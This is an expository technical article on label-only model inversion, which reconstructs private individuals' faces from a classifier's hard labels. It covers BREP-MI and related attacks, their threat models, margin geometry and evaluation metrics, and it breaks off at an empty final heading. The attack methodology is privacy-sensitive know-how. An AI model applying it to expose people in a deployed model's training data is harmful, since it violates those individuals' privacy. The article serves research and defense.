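# Label-only model inversion: reconstructing a classifier's classes from its predicted labels

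## What the attacker can ask, what is sought and how success is scored

Model inversion is a privacy attack in which someone who can use a trained model, but cannot see its training data, tries to work out what those data look like. Suppose a company trains a face classifier on private photographs of 1,000 people. Anyone can submit a picture and get back a name, without any indication of how confident the classifier was. In label-only model inversion, the attacker tries to produce a likeness of one of the 1,000 people from those names alone.

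In this example the classifier is the *target model*, the person whose face the attacker wants is the *target class*, and the bare name is a *hard label*. Actual experiments are similar. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) used CelebA, a research collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. They trained their target models on photographs of 1,000 of those people and attacked 300 of them.

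Inversion tries to reconstruct a person's face from their name, whereas membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already holds was used to train the model. Membership inference can also do harm. MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces* (2021) gives a medical example: someone who learns that a patient's data went into a model associated with a disease may have learned that the patient has the disease. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) note in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* that the two attacks differ greatly when only labels are available. An attacker can guess membership by measuring how much a record must change before its label does and comparing the result with a threshold, but that measurement is far from enough to reconstruct an image.

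The attacker also does not recover a particular training photograph. CelebA has about twenty photographs per person, and an accurate classifier returns the same name for all of them, so the name cannot distinguish one from another. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) concludes that when the attacker has only a label, the goal shifts from the exact input to a representative one. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, use "reconstruction" for a specific input and "recovery" for a representative image of an identity, though most other authors use "reconstruction" for both. How much a representative image reveals depends on what the classes are. If a label belongs to one person, a successful attack produces that person's face, whereas a typical image for the label "dog" shows no particular dog.

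*Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) warned that inversion may yield only prototypes that barely resemble the data that defined the class, because deep networks confidently assign labels across large regions of input space that contain no real data.

### Three levels of access

Researchers sort inversion attacks by what the attacker can obtain from the target model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has all the model's parameters and can therefore compute a gradient, which shows how fast the target class's score rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker can start from any image and use the gradient to adjust its pixels and raise the score.

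In the next setting the attacker can only submit inputs, but gets back confidence scores, one number for each class. The literature calls this "black-box", although a model that returns only labels is at least as opaque. The attacker can alter an image slightly, see whether the target's score went up, and approximate a gradient from many such trials. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, did this for small greyscale faces of about 10,300 pixels. Each approximate gradient took roughly two queries per pixel. The attack took about a minute on average against a classifier with no hidden layers, but they estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days against their deeper networks. Later attacks used the scores more efficiently. Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model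 Inversion Attacks*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to pick promising candidate faces, with a reward computed from the confidence scores.

With label-only access the attacker submits an input $x$ and receives

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c} f_c(x),$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the model's score for class $c$. The attacker learns which class came first and never sees the scores themselves.

The white-box attack PPA, as described in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), shows how much an attacker loses without confidence scores, because it uses them at every stage. PPA samples random candidates and keeps those with the highest confidence for the target class, improves them by following gradients, and then keeps the results whose confidence holds up best when the image is randomly altered. A label-only attacker can check at each stage whether a candidate receives the target label, but needs another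 way to rank two candidates that both receive it.

### From dosing models to bare labels

The first model inversion attack, in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), targeted a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of the anticoagulant warfarin from medical history, demographic data and genetic markers. The attacker knows a patient's dose and background, runs the model with each possible value of a genetic marker, and chooses the value that best fits the known dose. This found the right value in up to 58% of cases, compared with 36% for guessing without the model.

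A picture has too many possible values to try them all, so the 2015 work adjusted an image to raise the classifier's confidence score. It tested this on classifiers for 40 people. Paid workers saw a reconstruction beside five photographs. When the right person was among the five, workers picked them out up to 87% of the time for the simplest classifier. According to the same article, getting a face out of an interface that returned only a class label "would seem impossible".

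This method had little success against deep networks until *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) confined the search to images from a *generator*, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a plausible picture. The attacker trains the generator on other people's faces. Nearly all later attacks on face classifiers do the same.

Label-only attacks arrived in 2022, and more than one group called its attack the first. That January, *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) described a label-only attack on tabular records. The attacker tries each value of one sensitive attribute and collects the cases where only one value makes the model predict correctly, then trains an attack model on those cases to infer the attribute in other records. In March, Ye and colleagues reconstructed images from labels, but their attacker starts with images from the target class, such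 as profile shots of the person whose frontal view is wanted. Kahla and colleagues' attack, Boundary-Repelling Model Inversion (BREP-MI), requires no pictures of the target. Its claim to be first is the one that matters for the company's face classifier.

Other methods followed within a year or so. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, used the target model's labels to train copies of it, then inverted the copies. They call this attack LOKT. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) used the labels to train an image generator that takes a label as input.

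### What the label-only attacker knows

BREP-MI and LOKT both assume that the attacker knows the target model's task but nothing about its architecture. Here the task is face recognition, which the service's description or the labels themselves would reveal. Both also assume that the attacker has *public data*, meaning images of the same kind as the private ones but of different people. For faces, these are easy to get from research collections or by crawling the web, and they show how faces in general vary.

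The attacker may also submit as many inputs as the attack needs, choosing each based on earlier answers. This is the most generous of the assumptions, because commercial services limit queries per minute and may ban a user who sends unusually many. Kahla and colleagues measure how many queries their attacks use but don't set a fixed limit. Their attacks are also *targeted*, which makes the attacker's task harder because the 300 people are named in advance and the attacker may not swap a difficult face for an easy one.

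Kahla and colleagues justify studying the label-only setting by observing that a service for ordinary users has no need to expose raw scores. Ye and colleagues add that owners withhold scores specifically to stop inversion attacks. If inversion works from labels alone, withholding scores is not enough to stop it.

### The margin and the search problem

Every possible input receives some label. The inputs that receive the target label make up the target class's *decision region*, and the surface where the label changes is its *decision boundary*. To say how firmly an input belongs to the target class $c^*$, Kahla and colleagues define the *margin*,

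$$M(x) = f_{c^*}(x) - \max_{c \neq c^*} f_c(x),$$

the target's score minus the best score of any rival. If the target scores 7 and the runner-up 5, the margin is 2, whatever the other 998 people score. The margin is positive inside the decision region, zero on the boundary and negative outside.

Kahla and colleagues reason that the most representative input of a class is the one the model can best tell apart from all other classes, and so they look for the input with the largest margin. Nguyen and colleagues state the goal as maximising the logarithm of the target's probability. The two goals are close. If the scores are logits, the raw values that a softmax function turns into probabilities, then a margin of $M$ among $K$ classes confines the target's probability to the range

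$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-M}} \;\le\; P(c^* \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}.$$

With 1,000 classes, a margin of 10 guarantees a probability above 95%.

Maximising $M$ over raw pixels goes wrong even with full access. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, and almost all such lists look like noise. When Zhang and colleagues ran the 2015 method against deep face classifiers, it returned patterns that the target models assigned to the right person and in which no face was visible. The attacker therefore searches over the generator's input, the *latent vector* $z$, and solves

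$$\max_{z} \; M(G(z)),$$

where $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from $z$. Every candidate is now at least roughly a face.

A white-box attacker would solve this by gradient ascent. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is the product of the derivative of the image with respect to $z$ and the derivative of the margin with respect to the image. The attacker can compute the first because they own the generator, but the second requires the target model's parameters.

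Score-based search fails for a different reason. It needs the difference between $M(G(z+\delta))$ and $M(G(z))$ for a small step $\delta$, but a hard label reveals only whether $M$ is positive. Deep inside the decision region, every small step returns the same label, so every measured difference is zero. Labels give information about direction only where they change. *Robust Privacy* (2026) explains that label-only inversion exploits these changes by making small perturbations and using the record of which ones flip the label as a signal for optimisation. BREP-MI uses this signal to move the latent vector away from nearby points that lose the target label.

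Even the labels of all possible inputs would not determine where the margin is largest. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) notes that adding the same affine function to all the logits, or multiplying them all by the same positive constant, leaves every label unchanged. Neither change moves the margin's peak, because the added function cancels in the margin and the constant scales the margin equally everywhere. But a positive factor that varies from input to input also preserves every label, and it can move the peak. A label-only attacker who aims for the peak must therefore also assume something about how the margin relates to the shape of the decision region.

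### How researchers score the result

A real attacker has no way to check a reconstruction against the private photographs. Researchers do, because they trained the target model themselves. The 2015 study relied on human judges, which is slow. *The Secret Revealer* replaced them with an *evaluation classifier*, a second network that also learns to recognise the private identities. For CelebA, Zhang and colleagues took a face-recognition network trained on a much larger collection and adjusted it to the people in the target model's training set, on whom it reached 96% accuracy. *Attack accuracy* is the share of reconstructions that the evaluation classifier assigns to the target class:

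$$\text{attack accuracy} = \frac{\text{reconstructions assigned to their target class}}{\text{all reconstructions}}.$$

The evaluation classifier has to differ from the target model, because an attacker can find images that the target model assigns to the intended class but that no one else would recognize as that class. The pixel patterns from the 2015 method had an attack accuracy of 0% on all three deep networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) describes a target model trained only on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and an attacker whose public data held only 5 to 9. When the target class was 0, the method from *The Secret Revealer* tended to produce sixes, which the target model classified as zeros. The evaluation classifier was trained on all ten digits, and attack accuracy over the five private digits was 8%.

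With 1,000 people in the classifier, chance accuracy is 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues also scored realistic faces made from public data without consulting the target model. These reached 0%, so a high score cannot come from realism alone. Their white-box attack reached between 28% and 46%, depending on the target model. Even perfect reconstructions might not score 100%, because an evaluation classifier with 96% accuracy would misjudge some genuine photographs too. The BREP-MI experiments used one reconstruction for each of 300 targets, so a single face changes the score by a third of a percentage point.

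Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* averages over five images per identity and also reports a laxer top-5 score, which counts a success whenever the target is among the evaluation classifier's five highest-ranked classes. Liu and Zhu instead measure "strict success", which requires both the target model and an independent evaluator to classify the image as the intended person. The extra condition changes little for BREP-MI, because its search keeps only points that the target model assigns to the target class. An attack that works through a copy of the target model has no such guarantee. Both measures assume that the evaluation classifier can stand in for a human observer, which later work has questioned.

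## Limiting the search to plausible images and finding a first match

A face classifier learns from photographs of faces, so its training does not determine what it should return for the far larger number of inputs that are not faces. A search over raw pixels ends among those inputs. Suppose the target's score rises at rate $g_i$ as pixel value $i$ increases. Changing every value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the score, increases it by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. With 12,288 values, the sum can be large even when each change is too small to see. The easiest way to get a high score is therefore to make thousands of small, unrelated changes that look like noise, rather than the coordinated changes that would give the picture a different nose or jaw.

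Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured how much of the gradient consists of face-like changes. A generated face can change in only $k$ independent directions and remain an image the generator can make, where $k$ is the length of the latent vector. They projected the gradient onto those directions and took the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection, so a score of 1 means the gradient lies entirely within them. A random direction in the space of $d$ pixel values scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.09 for $k=100$ and $d=12{,}288$. The gradients of ordinarily trained classifiers scored only slightly higher. At a score of 0.1, 99% of the gradient's squared length lies outside the $k$ directions.

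The problem remains when an attacker sees only labels, because moving away from the decision boundary in pixel space could lead deeper into noise.

### The generator and its latent space

In most of these attacks, the generator that keeps the search among plausible images is one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The other half, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real photographs in the public data. Each training step also adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. If training goes well, the generator turns random latent vectors into images that resemble the public photographs.

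BREP-MI then keeps the generator fixed and searches over the latent vector $z$. White-box attacks often add a penalty for images that the discriminator rejects. Kahla and colleagues' stated objective has no such penalty, so the realism of their images depends on the generator alone. They say that the latent vector is shorter than the image but do not give its length. Peng and colleagues used a latent vector of 100 numbers for GANs in white-box attacks on CelebA faces of the same size. That length would reduce BREP-MI's search from 12,288 dimensions to 100.

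In the smaller space, a small step in $z$ also alters the face as a whole, for instance its hair, pose or apparent age. The effect of one latent number on the margin is the inner product of the pixel gradient with the resulting change in the image. Any part of the gradient perpendicular to all such changes has no effect, which Peng and colleagues describe as implicit denoising. Their analysis concerns white-box attacks, but the restriction applies equally to a label-only attacker, who submits only generated images.

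*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls this restriction an "image prior", meaning what the attacker knows about images of this kind before querying the target model. The search can still produce bad images, because the generator learned to make faces from latent vectors with typical values and the search can move outside that range. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, found that the reinforcement-learning attack of Han and colleagues sometimes produced badly distorted pictures that the evaluation classifier still assigned to the target with high confidence. Keeping the latent values within a range around their average reduced the problem.

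### Drawing until the label matches

BREP-MI can only start from a point that already has the target label. To find one, the attacker draws a random $z$, submits $G(z)$, and repeats until the classifier returns that label.

Let $p$ be the share of the generator's output that receives the target label. The draws are independent, so the chance that the first match comes on draw $n$ is $(1-p)^{n-1}p$, and the expected number of draws is

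$$\mathbb{E}[n] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n(1-p)^{n-1}p = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If 1,000 people had equal shares, the first match would take 1,000 draws on average. The chance of finding no match in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$, so a 95% chance of success takes about $3/p$ draws, or 3,000 in this example.

An attacker with several targets can use the same draws to search for all of them, since every query returns some person's label. If all 1,000 classes are equally likely to be returned, finding at least one image for each of 300 targets takes about 6,300 draws, or 21 per target. If some classes are less likely than others, the rarest target largely determines the total, because the expected number of draws is at least $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that a draw receives that target's label.

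Some people's shares of the generated images are much larger than others'. Li and colleagues used a classifier of 8,631 people from VGGFace2, another collection of face photographs, to label images from two generators, one trained on CelebA and one on FFHQ, a more varied collection. The table gives the percentage of people to whom the classifier assigned no images. The last column shows the percentage calculated for a generator whose images were equally likely to be assigned to each person.

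| Images drawn | CelebA generator | FFHQ generator | If shares were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88.1% | 84.5% | 75% |
| 5,000 | 82.4% | 75.7% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 74.9% | 66.0% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 65.9% | 53.8% | 10% |

After 20,000 draws from the CelebA generator, about two thirds of the people had no matching images, while 4.6% had more than ten each. After 40,000 draws, over half still had no match, because most of the new images matched people who already had many. Li and colleagues attribute this to the combinations of facial features that each collection contains. Few generated images match a person whose combination is unusual in the public data, and a more advanced generator trained on the same photographs barely helps.

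Finding a first match can be too expensive when a person receives a very small share of the images. If the classifier assigns none of 20,000 images to someone, that person's share is probably below 1 in 6,700. For someone with a share of one in a million, a first match would cost \$1,000 on average at \$0.001 per query, which Li and colleagues cite as the low end of prices for commercial face recognition. They conclude that attacking every person in a classifier this large is not feasible with labels alone. They propose instead exposing as many people as possible with few queries, starting with those who receive the most images.

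In the CelebA experiments, BREP-MI found a starting point for all 300 targets. The classifier had 1,000 classes, and the generator's training images came from the same collection. Class-conditional generators, which take a label as well as random numbers as input, can narrow the search, but the label-only attack that uses one still needs at least one matching image to learn from. The Trap-MID defense blocks BREP-MI by keeping it from finding a usable first match.

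### Why the first match is a poor likeness

The target label shows only that the margin is positive, so an attacker who finds several matches cannot rank them. Confidence scores would make ranking possible. In experiments with the white-box attack PPA, for instance, Peng and colleagues drew 2,000 latent vectors per class and kept the best 100.

A random match is also unlikely to be near the middle of its decision region. If the region were a ball in 100 dimensions, 99.4% of its volume would lie in the outermost 5% of its radius, so a point picked uniformly from inside would almost certainly be near the surface. The ball is only an illustration, since real decision regions have other shapes and generators do not sample them uniformly.

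Kahla and colleagues write that the first match is "almost never" representative of its class. The closest figure they report is an attack accuracy of 23%, for points around which every image sampled at a distance of 2 in latent space kept the target label. Although 2 was the smallest distance they used, the search took an average of 37 rounds to reach such points, so most of them had already improved on the first match. By the end of the search, accuracy was 75.67%.

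A poor starting point has little effect on the final result. Three runs against the same CelebA classifier, each with different random starting points, ended at 75.67%, 76.33% and 75.67%.

### How much the public data matter

In their main experiments, Kahla and colleagues took the private and public photographs from the same collection, so the two sets showed different people in the same style. Li and colleagues object that this makes inversion easier than it would be in practice. To test a harder case, Kahla and colleagues repeated the attack with a generator trained on a different collection, FFHQ.

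| Private data | People in the matching public data | Accuracy, generator from same collection | Accuracy, generator from FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 9,177 | 75.67% | 46.00% |
| Pubfig83 | 33 | 66.00% | 80.00% |
| FaceScrub | 330 | 35.68% | 39.20% |

They attribute this to two opposing effects. FFHQ differs from the private photographs, which hurts the attack, but it contains many more people than the 33 or 330 left over from the two smaller collections, and a generator trained on so few cannot produce a wide enough range of faces. CelebA's 9,177 public identities already provide that range, so replacing them with FFHQ mostly hurts the attack.

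The fall on CelebA is large, from 227 of 300 people to 138. The rise on Pubfig83 is seven people out of 50, which alone could be luck, but the white-box attack from *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* also improved on the same 50 people, from 31 to 44. That attack also lost accuracy on CelebA and gained on FaceScrub, so the pattern is not specific to label-only attacks.

A comparison by Peng and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of variety, because neither of its public collections matched the private one. They attacked a CelebA classifier with a white-box method that uses a class-conditional generator. Attack accuracy was 32% with FaceScrub as public data and 89% with FFHQ. A broad collection is therefore much better than a narrow one for an attacker who cannot get photographs from the same source as the private ones. For such an attacker, the 46% on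 CelebA is also a better guide to what to expect from BREP-MI than the 75.67%.

A harder test is to train the generator on data that excludes the private kinds of object entirely, not just the private individuals. Kahla and colleagues used the same split of handwritten digits as *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, training the generator on 5 to 9 and the target model on 0 to 4. The first match for 0 looked like a 6, but the search brought it closer to a 0, and the result for 4 improved similarly. The first matches for 2 and 3 were noise, yet the attack on 3 still worked. The attack succeeded on four of the five digits.

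The experiment produced only one reconstruction for each of five classes, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. It shows that a generator can produce images of classes missing from its training data. It also shows that an attacker can use predicted labels to correct a wrong first guess, since this attacker had no images of zeros from which to learn their shape.

### What comes from the generator and what from the target model

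Most of the detail in a finished face reconstruction cannot have come from the target model. If the model assigns a share $p$ of the generator's images to a class, finding the first match for that class provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, or just under 10 bits for a share of one in a thousand. Everything else in the picture comes from the generator and chance, including the lighting, the background and any feature the classifier doesn't use. Later queries add information, but only about differences that affect the label.

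The information that identifies the person comes from the target model. *The Secret Revealer* suggested this with its 0% score for faces made without that model. BREP-MI's CelebA run used the same generator throughout, and accuracy rose from 23% at the smallest distance to 75.67% at the end. The generator's training data included no photographs of these people, so the improvement must come from the labels.

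The generator nevertheless limits which people the attack can expose. With a different generator, the attack reached 89 fewer of the 300 CelebA identities, even though it still had the private classifier's labels. Li and colleagues listed the 300 people, out of 8,631, who were easiest to reach with each of their two generators. After 40,000 draws, the lists had 63 names in common, whereas two random lists would share about 10. Some people are thus easy to reach with either generator, but about four fifths of each list changed with the public data.

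Kahla and colleagues used a separate classifier to check whether reconstructions had the right attributes, and report 96% for baldness, 91% for glasses and 58% for whether the person is young. Few people in CelebA are bald, so a generator that never drew a bald head would also score well on baldness. The high figures don't show how much the target model revealed without the scores of random generated faces for comparison.

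With newer sources of images, reconstructions depend even more on the prior and less on the target model. An attacker no longer has to train a generator, and Li and colleagues downloaded theirs. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* uses no collected public data and instead prompts Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, for a realistic picture of each named class. The attacker submits the pictures to the target model and discards those that get the wrong label. In the label-only version, any remaining picture can serve as the reconstruction. If the class is "cat", the result is a cat that the image generator could have drawn without the target model, which was used only to check the label. The method also needs a descriptive class name. A private person's name helps only if the image generator has already learned that person's face.

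An attacker who trains a GAN can check which people are in the training set, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images may have been trained on the private photographs themselves. That possibility undermines the assumption that public and private data have no class in common, and it means that a good likeness is no evidence of a leak from the target model. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* acknowledges that its image generator may have trained on the standard collections used in its tests. It therefore added a small collection of dogs, birds and cats taken from video frames, with the cats filmed specially, because these pictures were presumably not in the generator's training data.

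## Why inputs far from the decision boundary tend to look typical of their class

A label-only attacker cannot see the margin, so BREP-MI looks instead for a point whose surroundings all receive the target label. Kahla and colleagues base this on an intuition: the farther a point is from the decision boundary of its class, the better it represents the class. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Training pushes the examples of a class away from the decision boundary.
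2. Distance from the boundary therefore tracks the margin.
3. The point deepest inside the decision region therefore has the largest margin and is a good likeness of the class.

None of these steps holds for every classifier. In some simple ones, distance tracks the margin perfectly and yet no point is deepest.

### Three points that could be called the centre

Kahla and colleagues refer to both the "center" and the "centroid" of a class, and either word could mean any of three points. The first is the mean of the class's images. The second is the margin peak, the input with the largest margin. The third is the *class centre*, the point farthest from the decision boundary, which is also the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the decision region. The attacker's stated objective is to find the margin peak, but BREP-MI's search approximates the class centre.

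A small example shows when the three coincide. Let each input be a single number, and let three equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The target class has its mean at 0 and its rivals have theirs at −4 and 4. If each class's score is the logarithm of its density, the target's margin over a rival with mean $\mu$ is

$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2} - \frac{x^2}{2} = \frac{\mu^2}{2} - \mu x.$$

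The smaller of the two margins is $M(x) = 8 - 4|x|$. The decision region runs from −2 to 2, and the mean, the margin peak and the class centre are all at 0.

If the right-hand rival moves from 4 to 8, the margin becomes the smaller of $8+4x$ and $32-8x$, and the decision region runs from −2 to 4.

| Point | Position | Margin | Distance to boundary | Density, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
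| Mean | 0 | 8 | 2 | 100% |
| Class centre | 1 | 12 | 3 | 61% |
| Margin peak | 2 | 16 | 2 | 14% |

The target's own examples have not changed, but the margin peak has moved two standard deviations away from their mean, and the class centre has moved half as far. An attacker who finds the class centre from labels therefore gets a more typical example here than one who maximises the score.

The three points coincide when other classes surround a class symmetrically. Otherwise, being far from the class's mean is different from being near the boundary. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) puts training examples near another class in one group and correctly labelled examples far from their own class's mean in another.

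### Classifiers with no deepest point

With a rival on only one side, the class centre and the margin peak both disappear. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction and means at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The margin of the class at $\mu$ is

$$M(x) = \frac{\lVert x+\mu\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\,\mu\cdot x}{\sigma^2}.$$

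The squared terms cancel, so the most accurate classifier for this problem is linear. Its boundary is the surface $\mu\cdot x=0$, and the distance from $x$ to it is $\mu\cdot x/\lVert\mu\rVert$. The margin is therefore proportional to the distance, and neither has an upper limit.

If $\lVert\mu\rVert=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the class mean has a margin of 8 and a probability of 99.97%. A point five times as far from the boundary in the same direction has a margin of 40, but its density is about $10^{-14}$ of the density at the mean. The classifier's extra confidence is correct, because an input there would almost certainly belong to the class. But such inputs almost never occur, and the margin doesn't measure how often an input occurs. The margin also stays the same when $x$ moves at right angles to $\mu$, so an image with 12,288 pixel values can change in 12,287 independent directions without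 affecting it.

Kahla and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, the direction they estimate approaches the gradient as the sampling sphere grows. In this example, an input that keeps following the gradient passes through the class and then moves beyond it.

Deep networks can behave the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active units, such a network computes an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one affine function in each. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, and it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.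 From there on, the score of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k.$$

The gap between two classes then grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every starting direction, some class's probability approaches 1, provided no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region.

This depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from the data, every bump fades to zero, so all classes receive nearly equal probabilities. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network and adds a class whose score exceeds all the others far from the training data.

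Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Those limits guarantee that the margin has a peak, but the image there may still be a poor likeness of its class. In the two-class Gaussian example, the peak would be an image in which every pixel that affects the margin is fully dark or fully bright.

### What closes the region off

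Unlike these examples, a label-only attack on faces involves many classes besides the target, and the attacker can submit only images that the generator produces.

Rival classes can enclose a decision region if they lie on every side of it. Enclosing a region in $n$ dimensions takes at least $n+1$ flat boundaries, just as a triangle needs three sides and a tetrahedron four faces, so a latent vector of 100 numbers would require at least 101 rivals. Each class has 999 rivals in a classifier of 1,000 people, which could be enough, but only 49 in the Pubfig83 classifier. This count is only a guide, because boundaries in latent space are generally curved, and curved boundaries can enclose a region with fewer rivals. Still, BREP-MI reached 66% attack accuracy on Pubfig83, which suggests that it does not need many rivals.

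The generator accounts for how plausible an image is, which the margin does not measure. In the two-class Gaussian example, an attacker whose generator produced only ordinary examples could never submit the point with a margin of 40. The example with the largest available margin would lie somewhat farther from the boundary than the mean, much as a caricature exaggerates what distinguishes one person from the others.

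The search can still leave the generator's usual range, so the region with the target label is bounded only if unusual latent vectors produce images that get other labels. BREP-MI's results suggest that they usually do. For all 300 targets in the main CelebA experiment, the search found a sphere of radius 7.43 on which every sampled point kept the target's label. It found such a sphere of radius 12.55 for 71% of targets, 21.21 for only five, and 35.84 for one.

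These radii do not prove that the regions are closed, since the search stops after 1,000 unsuccessful rounds at one radius. They are also large. If the latent vector consists of 100 standard normal numbers, as is common, its typical length is about 10. A sphere of radius 12.55 around such a point would lie mostly outside the generator's usual range, and the boundary found there might be where the generator stops producing normal faces. Attack accuracy was lower for the few targets with the largest spheres, which Kahla and colleagues attribute to a less accurate estimate of direction.

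### Training raises the margin but can shrink the distance

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, $-\log P(c\mid x)$, where $c$ is the correct class. An example with margin $M$ has a loss of at least $\log(1+e^{-M})$. This lower bound falls as $M$ grows but never reaches zero, so training still favours larger margins after the classifier labels every example correctly. It is easy to assume from this that the examples also end up farther from the boundary. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021), for instance, bases its method on the claim that training examples usually lie much farther from the boundary than random noise does.

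Measurements during training contradict the assumption. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. After each pass through the training data, they estimated an image's distance from the decision boundary as the smallest change that would alter its label, averaged over 1,000 images. The average distance rose sharply after the first pass and then declined, even late in training when error rates were already low. Training and test images showed the same pattern. Misclassified images were on average closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

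Larger margins and shorter distances are compatible. For a small change, the distance to the boundary is roughly

$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{M(x)}{\lVert \nabla M(x)\rVert},$$

the margin divided by how steeply it falls. If training raises the margin from 2 to 10 and makes the slope ten times as steep, the distance halves. Mickisch and colleagues offer no firm explanation for the decline, but they found that adversarial training largely prevented it. This kind of training teaches a classifier to keep its label when someone changes an image slightly in order to fool it.

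Their result matters less for BREP-MI than it first appears to, because they measured the distance to the boundary in the worst direction. They note that the boundary seems to be close in a few directions and much farther away in most. BREP-MI tests 32 random directions at a time. If 2% of a sphere lay outside the decision region, all 32 points would still receive the target label about half the time. The search therefore finds a point that is far from the boundary in most directions, but this need not be the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region. The generator also rules out many of the worst directions.

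### When distance does track the margin

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a classifier "margin-consistent" if ranking inputs by margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance from the boundary. They compared the two rankings on 10,000 test images for adversarially trained classifiers. The rank correlation reached 0.86, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 93% of image pairs. Two classifiers had much weaker correlations.

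This is good evidence for the second step of the argument, but only for robust classifiers. Ngnawé and colleagues left out ordinarily trained classifiers because their images can all lie so close to the boundary that differences in distance may mean little. BREP-MI's target models were ordinarily trained. The generator may make them behave more like robust classifiers by excluding fragile pixel changes, but no one has measured the correlation in latent space.

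Ngnawé and colleagues also show where the relationship comes from. A network's last layer computes each score as $f_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image. In the space of features, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is flat, and its distance from $h$ is

$$\frac{f_i - f_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert}.$$

If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the distance to the nearest boundary is the margin divided by a constant.

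Trained networks tend towards this arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described how the features of each class's examples converge on the class's mean feature vector when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the class means also spread out as far as possible, roughly into a simplex, and the weight vectors align with these means. A simplex is the many-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, with every corner equally far from every other.

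In the ideal case the mean feature vector is also the best-scoring one, up to its length. Let the $K$ weight vectors have length 1 and sum to zero, and let all the constants $b_k$ be equal. The best rival's score is at least the average of the rivals' scores, so

$$M(h) \;\le\; w_{c^*}\cdot h - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq c^*} w_j\cdot h \;=\; \frac{K}{K-1}\, w_{c^*}\cdot h.$$

For features of a fixed length, the right-hand side is largest when $h$ points along $w_{c^*}$, which is also the direction of the class mean. In that direction, all the rival classes have equal scores and the two sides are equal. The class mean, the point with the largest margin and the point farthest from the boundary then all lie in the same direction. But doubling the length of $h$ still doubles the margin, so neural collapse gives the class a central direction without giving the margin a maximum.

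Real networks only approach this ideal. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the pattern starts to form before the network fits all its training data and strengthens gradually. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not hold on test images, even for a standard network on a standard dataset. This weakens the link to inversion, because every image the attacker generates is new to the target model. A typical feature vector also does not guarantee a typical image, since very different images can have nearly the same features.

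### Do people find the deepest examples typical?

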